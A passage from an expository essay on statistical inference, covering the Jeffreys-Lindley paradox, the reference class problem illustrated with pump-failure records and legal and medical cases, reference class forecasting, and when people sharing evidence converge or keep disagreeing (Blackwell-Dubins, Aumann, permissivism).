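With 10,000 cases, an average of 0.0196 is somewhat surprising if there is no effect. But it is even more surprising under the alternative, which spreads its predictions over effects from about −2 to 2 and gives very little probability to values near 0.02. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) therefore treats the conflict as unsurprising. The frequentist test uses only what the null predicts, whereas the Bayesian test compares the null with a particular alternative. The Bayesian's main defence is that it makes little sense to reject a hypothesis if its rival explains the data worse.

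A frequentist can reply that the 15 to 1 comes largely from the prior. If the prior standard deviation of the effect is 0.02 instead of 1, the same data favour the alternative by about 2 to 1. If it is 10, they favour the null by about 147 to 1. A completely flat prior caused no trouble in estimating the flow, but here it would favour the null infinitely, whatever the data, which is why Robert also treats the paradox as a warning against using such priors in tests.

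The frequentist can also point out that a p-value of 0.05 was never meant to imply that the null is improbable or the effect important. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.04, which shows that the effect is tiny. Many frequentists would add that, with 10,000 cases, the researcher should demand a smaller p-value rather than use a fixed 5% level.

Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, sees a conflict between statistical and practical significance, which arises because people use "exactly 0" to mean a small range of acceptable values. The conflict disappears if the researcher instead asks whether the effect is between −0.05 and 0.05. With a flat prior, the effect has a 99.9% probability of being in that range, and the whole frequentist confidence interval is also inside it.

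This works well for a treatment or a new pump seal, which almost certainly has some effect, however small. It is less convincing in physics, where the null hypothesis of exactly no effect may be true. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, discusses tests of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, against a version with a new force of unknown strength. He reports that statisticians do not agree on how to resolve the paradox. Particle physicists usually demand five standard errors before they claim a discovery, and such a result would favor the null only if the prior for the new effect were more than about 270,000 standard errors wide.

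Bayesians also disagree among themselves. One who spreads her prior smoothly over all possible effects gets the frequentist's interval, from 0 to about 0.04, and gives "exactly 0" no probability. One who starts by giving "exactly 0" a probability of 50% ends up giving it 94%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same 10,000 measurements. To choose between the two priors, a researcher has to say whether she has any reason, before seeing the data, to think the effect could be exactly zero.

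## Choosing the reference class

The engineer can use a frequency only after deciding which pumps to count. In her records, the failure rate is 7.5% for this model, 30% for this site and 15% overall. The new pump has something in common with all three groups, so she has some reason to use each rate.

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person or thing has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another. In his invented example, nine out of ten Englishmen are worse off for living in Madeira, but nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) are better off. Both statistics can be true and both apply to John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, but they support opposite advice. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called this the problem of the reference class,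 the group of cases whose frequency someone uses to judge the case in hand. People have to choose a reference class, like a list of possibilities, before they can calculate anything.

### Six ways to use the pump records

Dawid asks for the probability that a student called Thomas will fail his statistics exam, given the results of many students on many exam papers. The probability could be the share of his other papers that Thomas failed, the share of other students who failed statistics, or the failure rate of all students on all papers. Dawid also considers combining these rates by adding Thomas's rate to the statistics rate and subtracting the overall rate.

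For the pump, the model replaces the student and the site replaces the paper. The calculation is 7.5% + 30% − 15% = 22.5%, which assumes that this site adds 15 percentage points to any model's failure rate. Adding rates this way cannot always be right, because a model with a 2% rate at a site with a 10% rate would have a failure rate of −3%.

Working with odds avoids impossible probabilities. The odds of failure are 0.176 for all pumps (15 to 85), 0.081 for this model and 0.429 for this site. The model multiplies the overall odds by 0.46, and the site multiplies them by 2.43. Together they give odds of 0.197, or a probability of 16.5%. Statisticians call this adding effects on the log-odds scale, because multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms. The method is correct if model and site are unrelated among the pumps that fail, and also among those that do not.

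The engineer could also multiply the probabilities themselves. This model fails half as often as the average pump, and pumps at this site fail twice as often as average, so the two effects cancel and the estimate is 15%.

| Method | Probability of failure | Assumption |
|---|---:|---|
| Count this model | 7.5% | The site makes no difference |
| Count this site | 30% | The model makes no difference |
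| Count all pumps | 15% | Neither matters, or they cancel |
| Add the effects | 22.5% | The site adds 15 points for every model |
| Multiply the odds | 16.5% | The site multiplies every model's odds by 2.43 |
| Multiply the probabilities | 15% | The site doubles every model's rate |

The choice affects whether she should buy a standby pump. With the threshold of 20%, she should buy one if she counts this site or adds the effects, but not if she uses any other method.

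All these figures obey the rules of probability. The records include no pump of this model at this site. Her probabilities for this model elsewhere, for other makes here and for this model here are about different pumps, and no rule of probability connects them. She could coherently give this model here a probability of 1% or 99%. Even if she judged the models exchangeable with each other, and the sites too, she would still have to decide how a model's effect combines with a site's.

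Combining the counts from several reference classes can sometimes settle a question that people think is open. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, quote an example about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian. But nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, and only 10 people paid, so one of the payers must be a Canadian scout, which means Alfred paid. If 20 people had paid, the counts would leave the question open, as they do for the pump.

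### Why subjectivists have the problem too

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every informative account of probability has a version of the reference class problem, though people often treat it as a difficulty for frequentists. Frequentists must say which class a frequency belongs to. Someone who defines probability by equally possible cases has to choose the list of cases. Carnap had to choose a language. A believer in propensities has to say whether the relevant set-up is this pump, this pump in sandy water, or this pump in sandy water with this maintenance crew.

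De Finetti can avoid the problem, because he required only coherence and gave no class any authority. Hájek objects that such a theory does not explain why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. Subjectivists who want to explain this usually tell the assessor to follow an "expert", a source whose numbers she should adopt when she knows them. In Lewis's Principal Principle, the expert is chance. The engineer does not know the pump's chance of failing, but she does know some frequencies and could treat those as her expert. However, the frequencies are 7.5%, 30% and 15%, depending on the reference class, and she cannot adopt all three. Subjectivists must therefore choose between a theory that gives no guidance and one that needs a reference class.

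Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is which of these numbers is *the* probability that the pump will fail. He answers that none of them is, because probability is always relative to something else. Kolmogorov defined conditional probabilities in terms of unconditional ones, whereas Hájek takes conditional probabilities as basic. A failure can then have a probability of 7.5% given the model and 30% given the site, just as a passenger can be moving relative to the track but not the train. Subjectivists who write P(A | K) already accept something similar.

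Hájek concedes that the engineer still faces the epistemological problem of choosing which conditional probability to act on. She wants the probability of failure given everything she knows, but none of her tables contains it.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well when one class is inside another. An insurer with good records for 50-year-old smokers should use them for a 50-year-old smoker, instead of the records for everyone aged 50.

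The rule does not help John Smith, because neither of his two classes, Englishmen and consumptives, is narrower than the other. Consumptive Englishmen are a narrower class than either, but Venn's example includes no statistics for them. Reichenbach thought people in such cases should draw no conclusion until they had learned more about the overlap. That may be good advice for a scientist, but Smith has to choose where to live in the meantime.

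"Reliable" is also a matter of degree. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate, calculated by the standard exact method, is 13% to 17% for all pumps, 2% to 20% for this model and 12% to 54% for this site. The broadest class gives the most precise estimate but is the least relevant to the new pump. At the other extreme, a class defined by everything the engineer knows about the new pump would contain only that pump, which has no record yet.

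Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, improves the rule by ignoring irrelevant features. A feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome and adds information that the other features don't provide. The colour of a traffic light is relevant to whether it is safe to drive on, but the colour of the car in front is not. The ideal class contains the cases that share every relevant feature with the case being judged. If there are too few such cases, Franklin recommends using broader classes, but he admits that combining them when they conflict is an unsolved problem. In an example he quotes, 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and there are no figures for Texan philosophers.

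### Causes

Knowing what causes an outcome can help when counts alone don't settle which reference class to use. Suppose the engineer reads the repair reports for the six pumps that failed at this site. If a faulty power supply destroyed most of them, and the plant has since replaced it, the 30% failure rate is weak evidence about the new pump. If sand wore them out, the site's failure rate is still relevant. She should then ask where the 40 pumps of this model were working. If they all pumped clean water, their low failure rate might be due more to the water than to the model.

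A causal explanation can also help us choose how to combine the figures. Suppose sand is a separate cause of failure that affects every model equally, and this model does better elsewhere only because it has a better motor. Without sand, 85% of average pumps would keep working, but only 70% do at this site, so a pump survives the sand with a probability of 0.70 / 0.85, or about 82%. The new pump has a 92.5% chance of surviving the other causes. If these are independent of the sand, its probability of failing is 1 − 0.925 × 0.824, or about 24%. If this model instead has stronger seals that also halve the damage from sand, it is more appropriate to halve the site's 30% failure rate, which gives 15%.

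A feature can be useful for choosing a reference class without being a cause of the outcome. Roth and Tolbert recall an incident at a Washington club where most attendants were black and few members were. A white woman handed her coat check to a black historian, who was a member, and told him to fetch her coat. He was not wearing the uniform that all the attendants wore. A uniform doesn't cause anyone to become an attendant, but because the club required attendants to wear one, it was far better evidence than race. The woman chose a reference class based on race and ignored the missing uniform, which she could see.

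Causal knowledge can be wrong, and two engineers may disagree about the seals. But they can check their beliefs by taking a pump apart, and they could not check a mere preference for one reference class that way.

### Letting the data choose

Lawyers have a reason to choose reference classes that help their clients. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to prove that the spill at least doubled her risk. She compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, but the company points out that she smokes. Suppose the risk after exposure is 4 in 10,000. If the background risk is 1.5 in 10,000 for the class she chose, the spill more than doubled her risk. If it is 3 in 10,000 once smoking is counted, the spill raised her risk by only a third.

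A jury would reject an absurd reference class, such as women who like sushi, own blue handbags and drive a red sedan. Both sides will therefore propose plausible classes, and intuition helps little in choosing between them.

Cheng treats the choice as an ordinary problem in statistics. A complicated curve can pass close to every point in a set of data but predict new points badly, because it has fitted random noise. A very simple curve can miss a real pattern. Narrow reference classes have the first fault and broad ones the second. Statisticians have formulas for balancing the two, such as Akaike's information criterion:

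AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of quantities someone estimates from the data, and L is the probability of the data when those quantities take their best-fitting values. Lower scores are better. A popular alternative, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), replaces the 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of cases, so it penalizes complexity more heavily. If the 40 pumps of this model and the 20 at this site are among the 1,000 on record, the scores are:

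| Division of the 1,000 pumps | AIC | BIC | Probability for the new pump |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 847.4 | 852.3 | 15% |
| By model | 847.2 | 857.1 | 7.5% |
| By site | 846.5 | 856.3 | 30% |
| By model and site | 846.4 | 861.2 | 15%, 16.5% or 22.5% |

If one side in a lawsuit proposed the model and the other the site, the site would score better on both AIC and BIC, but by less than one point, a difference statisticians usually regard as negligible. If the engineer can also leave the pumps undivided, that option has the best BIC by about four points. Using both model and site has the best AIC by a tiny margin, but the score does not show how to combine them. Adding the effects, multiplying the odds and multiplying the probabilities all fit the records equally well, because their predictions differ only for a pump of this model at this site.

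Cheng claims only that we can use such criteria to decide which of two proposed classes is better, because nobody knows how to find the best class. Franklin agrees that the approach is workable but points out that statisticians have other respectable methods and disagree about the theory behind them.

In *United States v. Shonubi*, one of the cases behind their exchange, the sentence depended on the total amount of heroin the defendant had smuggled, but only the amount from his last trip was known. Charles Shonubi worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. In 1991 customs officers at Kennedy Airport in New York caught him with 427.4 grams of heroin, after seven earlier trips on which he had not been caught. The trial judge first multiplied 427.4 by eight, which treated the last trip as typical of the others. After an appeals court rejected this, the judge used records of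 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport during the same period.

Franklin thinks it was reasonable to believe in advance that being a Nigerian drug courier was relevant to the amount and being a toll collector was not. But the records covered only smugglers who were caught, and those who got through may have carried different amounts. The appeals court also rejected the second estimate because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi, and he was sentenced for the 427.4 grams alone. A court may have good reasons to demand such evidence before lengthening a sentence, but an engineer who required it could not make forecasts.

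### Pooling the classes

The engineer can give a class partial weight by pooling, which moves its rate towards the overall rate. The fewer cases the class has, the further its rate moves. Suppose she represents the overall rate of 15% by adding 40 pumps, 6 of which failed, to each class. The rate for this model becomes (3 + 6)/(40 + 40) = 11.3%, and the rate for this site becomes (6 + 6)/(20 + 40) = 20%.

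| Weight of the overall rate | This model | This site | Adding the effects | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 pumps | 7.5% | 30% | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| 10 pumps | 9.0% | 25% | 19.0% | 15.7% |
| 40 pumps | 11.3% | 20% | 16.3% | 15.2% |

Pooling makes the choice between adding the effects and multiplying the odds less important. With a weight of 40 pumps, the two methods give answers about one percentage point apart. But the engineer still has to choose the weight. If she had records for many models and sites, she could estimate it from how much their rates differ, because a large weight makes sense only if most of them have similar rates.

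Pooling has a good record when there are many predictions to make. The statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players over each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Moving every average towards the group average cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds. It made some predictions worse, though, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones.

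### What many predictions can settle

Roth and Tolbert argue that this difference between one prediction and many is general. A hospital might have two computer models that predict which patients will have to return within 12 weeks. Each model makes thousands of predictions, and each prediction depends on which patients the model treats as similar. As one might expect, researchers have found that two equally accurate models often disagree about many people. The hospital can use these disagreements to improve the models.

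Suppose the models differ by more than 5 percentage points for 2,000 of 10,000 patients, and the second model gives the higher probability for 1,500 of those. For these 1,500 patients, the first model's predictions average 20% and the second's average 32%. Whatever share of them actually returned, it must differ from at least one of these averages by 6 points or more. The hospital then follows a procedure called Reconcile:

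1. It finds the patients about whom the models differ substantially, and separates those for whom the first model is higher from those for whom the second is.
2. It takes whichever of these groups is large enough to study and finds out what share of them returned. Suppose it is 30%.
3. It corrects a model whose average is too far from that share. Here it adds 10 points to each of the first model's predictions for the group.
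4. It repeats these steps until the models rarely differ substantially.

Each correction makes a model more accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. Adding 10 percentage points to the first model's predictions for the 1,500 patients reduces its score by 0.1² = 0.01 for those patients, or 0.0015 for all 10,000. Since the score cannot fall below 0, the corrections must eventually end.

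Roth and Tolbert give an idea of the work involved. If both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1, the hospital needs about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 records to make them agree within 5 points for 95% of patients, with 95% confidence. These figures are rough because they leave out constant factors. The number of records needed does not grow with the complexity of the models or the amount of information about each patient.

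The result means that a hospital with enough data never has to choose between two models that are equally well supported but disagree about many patients. But it doesn't show which prediction is right for a particular patient, who may be among the 5% for whom the models still disagree. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since two models that gave every patient the hospital's average rate would agree perfectly and be of little use. The hospital also has to assume that its future patients will be like those in its records, which is itself a choice of reference class.

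There are too few pump records to settle whether the probability is 7.5% or 15%. By the same rough formula, data on 1,000 pumps would bring the estimates of two predictive models within about 14 percentage points of each other for about 86% of pumps, so one could still give 7.5% and the other 15%. More data about other pumps would still not include this pump model at this site.

### Whether it is a problem at all

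Höltgen, who traces every probability to a method of prediction, writes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In his view, different methods can be reliable for different sets of cases, and people should choose one they expect to be reliable for the cases they care about. A manufacturer that sells this model to many sites and has to budget for warranty repairs should count by model, while a site manager who buys many makes should count by site. Each can be right about how many pumps will fail, even though they give this pump different probabilities.

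He also thinks that naming the reference class, as Hájek suggests doing, does not determine the probability. Two mortality tables may give different death rates for the same class of people, and two companies may keep different records of the same pump.

This is a good reply to the metaphysical problem. There is no hidden fact about which class is correct, and a person's purpose is often a good reason to choose one. But the engineer is buying one pump, and it belongs to both the manufacturer's set of cases and the site manager's, so she can't use her purpose to decide whether to believe 7.5% or 30%.

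The same question arises in medicine. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Höltgen presumes this figure came from statistics about women with a particular genetic mutation. He thinks she was right to regard it as her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on a method of prediction and was not a property her doctors had discovered in her.

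Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, defends a similar view using the example of cholesterol-lowering statins. In one low-risk population, 3% of untreated people have a heart attack within ten years, as do 2% of those who take a statin. Doctors commonly tell each patient that the drug lowers "your risk" from 3% to 2%, as if the risk were a tendency inside the patient. Fuller objects that nobody has shown that heart attacks happen by chance in this sense. Even if they do, patients' tendencies may differ greatly, since rates of heart attack and stroke range from less than 1% to over 50% across common groups of patients.

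Fuller compares two ways of reaching 3%. If a die has 100 faces and three are grey, a person can find the probability of rolling grey by examining the die. If an urn has 100 balls and three are grey, the probability that a drawn ball is grey comes from the contents of the urn, not from anything about that ball. Medical studies are like the urn, so Fuller interprets the 3% as how strongly a doctor should expect a heart attack, given the study and no other relevant information. The doctor can still compare 3% without treatment to 2% with it, but the difference does not show how many people the drug helped. It might have prevented heart attacks in 1% of people and done nothing to the rest, or prevented them in 3% and caused them in 2%.

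In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replies that Fuller has explained what the number means but not how to choose it. The patient may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and each of those classes has its own rate. If a patient takes two drugs that doctors have tested only separately, the benefits may add up, cancel out or turn into harm. Devanesan thinks assessors must estimate such tendencies from models of the causes and then match their beliefs to the estimates. He even says that without evidence about how the causes interact, a doctor cannot rationally adopt any probability.

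De Finetti distinguished what a probability means from how someone finds it, which suggests that Fuller and Devanesan are both partly right. Fuller acknowledges that his number still reflects the population and not the person, so his view doesn't settle which class to use. Devanesan's causal models are the better guide to that choice, and a subjectivist can use them without believing in propensities. But Devanesan's last claim is too strong, because the doctor has to decide whether to treat the patient, and a rough probability that takes several possible interactions into account is better than none.

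### Forecasting large projects

Using a reference class can improve forecasts even when the choice of class is disputable. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook, which the members estimated they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave his own estimate, but hadn't thought to use it. The book took another eight years.

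The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a method called reference class forecasting. Planners choose a class of finished projects, find out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and add enough to their own estimate to reduce the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl found that almost nine out of ten had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI recommended these additions to the British Department for Transport:

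| Kind of project | For a 50% risk of overrun | For a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---:|---:|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

An early use of the method was a review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The basic estimate was £255 million, and the planners had added about 25%, for a total of roughly £320 million. Using rail projects as the reference class, the reviewers estimated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50% risk of overrun and a budget of £400 million a 20% risk. The city's trams began running in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The route had changed since the review, so the comparison is approximate, but the reviewers' figures were closer to the final cost than the planners' total, though still far too low.

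The choice of class made a difference here too. A tram project resembles a rail project because trams run on rails, but it also resembles a road project because much of the work is digging up streets. With road projects as the reference class, the figure for a 20% risk would have been £337 million. Critics of Flyvbjerg's work also point out that the size of an overrun depends on the starting estimate, since early estimates are usually lower than those made when the builders sign a contract.

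In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference class forecasting with common forecasting techniques on data from real projects, and it was the most accurate for both cost and time. Its main advantage is probably that it makes people look at what happened to others before they become absorbed in their own plan. But a forecast can be good without being a count of similar cases. Höltgen notes that a weather simulation can use measurements so detailed that the same combination never occurs twice.

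### What the engineer can report

Others can criticize the engineer's choice of class if she names it, gives a causal reason for it, and calculates the probability under the main alternatives. Suppose five of the six repair reports mention sand, and the manufacturer attributes this model's good record to its motor. She could then report a probability of 24%, explaining that she started from the model's rate and treated sand as a separate danger. She would add that the probability is 15% if the model's seals resist sand as effectively as its motor resists other faults, 7.5% if the site makes no difference, and 30% if the model makes no difference.

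So the manager can see that the decision about the standby pump depends mostly on the seals. The most useful new evidence would be a record of how this model performs in sandy water, even a short one. Suppose the engineer's probability was 15%, and she gave it the weight of 20 cases. If she finds records of ten such pumps, four of which failed, her new probability is (3 + 4)/(20 + 10), or about 23%, which is enough to justify buying the standby pump.

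## When people with the same evidence give different numbers

Suppose the engineer gives the new pump a 9.5% probability of failing within a year and a colleague gives it 22%. The standby pump is worth buying if the probability is above 20%, so the manager needs to know why the two estimates differ.

Two people may give different numbers because one knows something the other doesn't, and that person should share it. They may also have framed the problem differently, perhaps by counting different pumps. Each should then work the problem both ways to find out which assumption matters. Or they may have the same evidence and frame but different priors. Each should then explain where their prior came from, and they should work out how much more data would make the priors unimportant. They can find out which of these explanations applies by swapping their written lists of background knowledge and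 recalculating.

### How quickly priors stop mattering

Suppose the engineer and the colleague both have the record of 3 failures in 40 and both judge the pumps exchangeable, so only their priors differ. The engineer uses the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), while the colleague, a pessimist, uses Beta(8,2). Someone with a Beta(*a*,*b*) prior reasons as if she had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes, so after *s* failures in *n* pumps she gives the next pump a probability of (*s* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*) of failing.

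| Record | Engineer, Beta(1,1) | Colleague, Beta(8,2) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 3 failures in 40 | 9.5% | 22% | 12.5 |
| 30 failures in 400 | 7.7% | 9.3% | 1.6 |
| 300 failures in 4,000 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 0.2 |

They still disagree about buying the standby pump after seeing the records of 40 pumps, but they agree after 400. How much evidence they need to agree depends on how firmly each holds the starting opinion. With a Beta(800,200) prior, the colleague would still start at 80%, but he would need the records of 4,000 pumps to come down to 22%.

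### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result that does not require exchangeable cases. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums it up by saying that all "rational (and not too opinionated) agents" will agree if they have enough data in common.

Let P and Q be the probabilities of two people who update by Bayes' rule. P expects to reach agreement with Q under these conditions:

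- They observe the same evidence, which keeps growing and would eventually settle every event they have opinions about.
- Any event to which Q gives a probability of 0 also has a probability of 0 for P. Mathematicians say that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.
- Both obey the addition rule for infinite lists of events as well as finite ones.

The theorem states that P then gives a probability of 1 to the following outcome: as the number of observations n grows, the largest value of

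|P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)|,

over all events A, approaches 0. The events include everything that might happen in the infinite future, so this is a much stronger kind of agreement than similar forecasts for the next pump. If the condition about zeros also holds in the other direction, both people expect to agree, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains.

Subjectivists have used such results to answer the charge of arbitrariness. If people can start with almost any probabilities and still come to agree, their starting probabilities seem not to matter much. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, quote a 1963 article in which Savage and two psychologists call this merging "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'".

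But the theorem is about what P expects. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on the Bayesian interpretation, it concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs. Two people could therefore both be certain that they will agree and both be wrong. The philosopher John Earman, whom Nielsen and Stewart also quote, complained that the phrase "almost surely" can be a rug "under which some unpleasant facts are swept".

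The third condition is awkward for de Finetti, who rejected the addition rule for infinite lists. Savage's postulates do not require that rule either. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that two people can satisfy those postulates, start with compatible opinions, see the same unlimited data and still disagree for ever.

### Zero priors

The second condition fails most simply when someone rules out a possibility that another person takes seriously. Suppose the only failure rates being considered are 10% and 30%. The engineer gives each a probability of 1/2, while her colleague is certain that the rate is 30%. A record of 3 failures in 40 is about 400 times as probable at a rate of 10% as at 30%, so the engineer's probability that the next pump fails drops from 20% to about 10%. Her colleague still says 30%, because the colleague gave the 10% rate a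 probability of 0, and multiplying 0 by 400 leaves it at 0.

If he had given the lower rate a probability of one in a million, a record of 9 failures in 120 would have raised that probability to more than 98%. Lindley advised never giving a probability of 0 to anything logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

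Nobody can follow the rule completely when a quantity varies continuously. With a uniform prior, the engineer gives every exact rate, including 10%, a probability of 0. Suppose a colleague is certain that the rate is exactly 10%, and he is right. Her forecasts for the next pump will approach his, but his probability that the rate is exactly 10% will stay at 1 and hers at 0.

Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rationality does not require absolute continuity. There is no one set of probabilities that everyone's must be compatible with, and agreeing in advance about what is impossible is already a good deal of agreement. Earman suggested that such agreement might be part of what makes a group a scientific community. If so, the theorem explains why members of a community converge, but not why an outsider should join them.

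### Different descriptions of the data

People can draw different evidence from the same record. Suppose 20 of the 40 pumps came from an old factory and 20 from a new one, and all 3 failures were among the old factory's pumps. The pump on order comes from the new factory. The engineer ignores which factory the pumps came from and says 9.5%. Her colleague, who now has a uniform prior too, counts only the new factory's pumps and says 1/22, or 4.5%. If the same pattern continues for 400 pumps, their estimates will move further apart, to 7.7% and 0.5%.

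They can resolve this by combining both descriptions into a larger one, in which the factory may or may not make a difference. All the pumps share one unknown rate if it makes no difference, and each factory has its own if it does. With uniform priors for all the rates, the record of 40 pumps favours "no difference" by about 1.2 to 1, which is too little to settle the question, but the record of 400 favours "a difference" by about 35 million to 1. By ignoring the factories, the engineer had in effect assigned a probability of 0 to the possibility that they make a difference.

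Two people can also move apart when they agree on every description. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts give these probabilities of winning an election to four candidates, of whom only one from each party can get past the primaries:

| | Candidate 1 (first party) | Candidate 2 (first party) | Candidate 3 (second party) | Candidate 4 (second party) | First party wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
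| First expert | 17% | 25% | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Second expert | 50% | 8% | 25% | 17% | 58% |

Candidates 1 and 3 win their primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate, and lowers the party's probability of winning to 33%. The second thinks it has chosen its stronger candidate, and raises the probability to 67%. Neither has made a mistake. Two people's probabilities move apart like this whenever the person who gave the event the higher probability thinks the news is more likely if the event occurs than if it does not, and the other person thinks the reverse. So if people disagree more after seeing the same evidence, that does not prove that any of them is biased, although they may be.

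### Data that cannot settle the question

Sometimes the evidence that would bring people's numbers closer together does not exist. In *A consensus–but it's a consensus of uncertainty*, Gelman (2026) describes a study by the statistician Jay Kadane and others of whether Atlantic hurricanes had become more frequent over 150 years. The early records come from ships and landfalls, whereas satellites now detect every storm, so the researchers had to estimate how many storms the early observers had missed. They could make the estimated frequency rise, fall or stay the same by changing the prior for one quantity in ways that seemed harmless.

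For example, suppose the records show 6 hurricanes a year in the early period and 10 a year now. If early observers caught 60% of hurricanes, there were actually 10 a year and the rate hasn't changed. If they caught 50%, there were 12, and hurricanes have become rarer. If they caught 75%, there were 8, and hurricanes have become more common. We could not learn how many hurricanes people missed in 1870 from another century of satellite pictures.

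### Aumann's theorem

People with different information can sometimes exchange just their probabilities instead of all their information. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

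In Aumann's example, two people have a uniform prior for a coin's probability of heads, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and says 1/3. When they hear each other's numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other made, because someone who got three heads and a tail would also say 2/3. Aumann's result implies that if they keep announcing and revising their numbers, the numbers will eventually match.

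Two people can still disagree when each knows the other's number. Suppose that one of four pumps, A to D, has a defective seal, and each is equally likely to be the one. An engineer learns from a test that it is A or B, but the test would not have distinguished C from D. Her colleague learns from a different test only that it is not D. She then gives a probability of 1/2 that the defective pump is A or D, and he gives 1/3.

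Each could have worked out the other's number in advance, but he does not know that she knows his. As far as he can tell, the defective pump could be C, and in that case she could not be sure that he had ruled out D. Once he announces 1/3, she knows that he has ruled out D, whatever her test showed. If her test had pointed to C or D, she would now know that the defective pump was C and would change her answer to 0. Instead she repeats 1/2, so he learns that it is A or B and changes his answer to 1/2.

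The proof starts with all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open. Her evidence divides these into groups, and she gives the same number in every group, so her number is also the probability of the event over all the groups together. His evidence divides the same situations differently, but by the same reasoning his number is also the probability of the event over all of them. Because they share a prior, there is only one such probability, so their numbers are equal.

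Without a common prior, the argument fails. The engineer and her colleague, with their Beta(1,1) and Beta(8,2) priors, could repeatedly tell each other their estimates of 9.5% and 22%, and neither would have a reason to change. Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But he thought this evidence was inconclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

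### Whether evidence permits only one number

Suppose two people have the same evidence, have made no mistakes and still give different numbers. On the view philosophers call *uniqueness*, at least one of them must be unreasonable. *Permissivism* is the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one reasonable answer.

The same question divides Bayesians. Williamson (2005), in *Philosophies of Probability*, calls a probability subjective if two people with the same background knowledge can disagree about it without either being wrong. Subjective Bayesians hold that rationality requires only coherence. Objective Bayesians, among them Jaynes and Williamson himself, add requirements meant to leave only one number for each body of knowledge.

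Roger White defended uniqueness in a 2005 article by imagining someone who has to decide whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose the evidence permits either a belief in guilt or a belief in innocence. Instead of weighing it, she could then take one of two pills at random, one that causes the first belief and one that causes the second. Since either belief would be reasonable, it is hard to see what she would lose by doing this, yet hardly anyone thinks it is as good a way to reach the truth as weighing the evidence.

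Miriam Schoenfield replied in 2014 that people weigh evidence by standards, and that someone who trusts her own standards expects to do better by applying them than by taking a pill. This seems right for probabilities. The colleague who says 22% expects to lose money if he bets at 9.5%, so he has a reason not to switch to the engineer's number even if he thinks she is reasonable. But he has to admit, uncomfortably, that with other, equally reasonable standards he would be just as confident of something else. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, also argues that White's case against permissivism fails.

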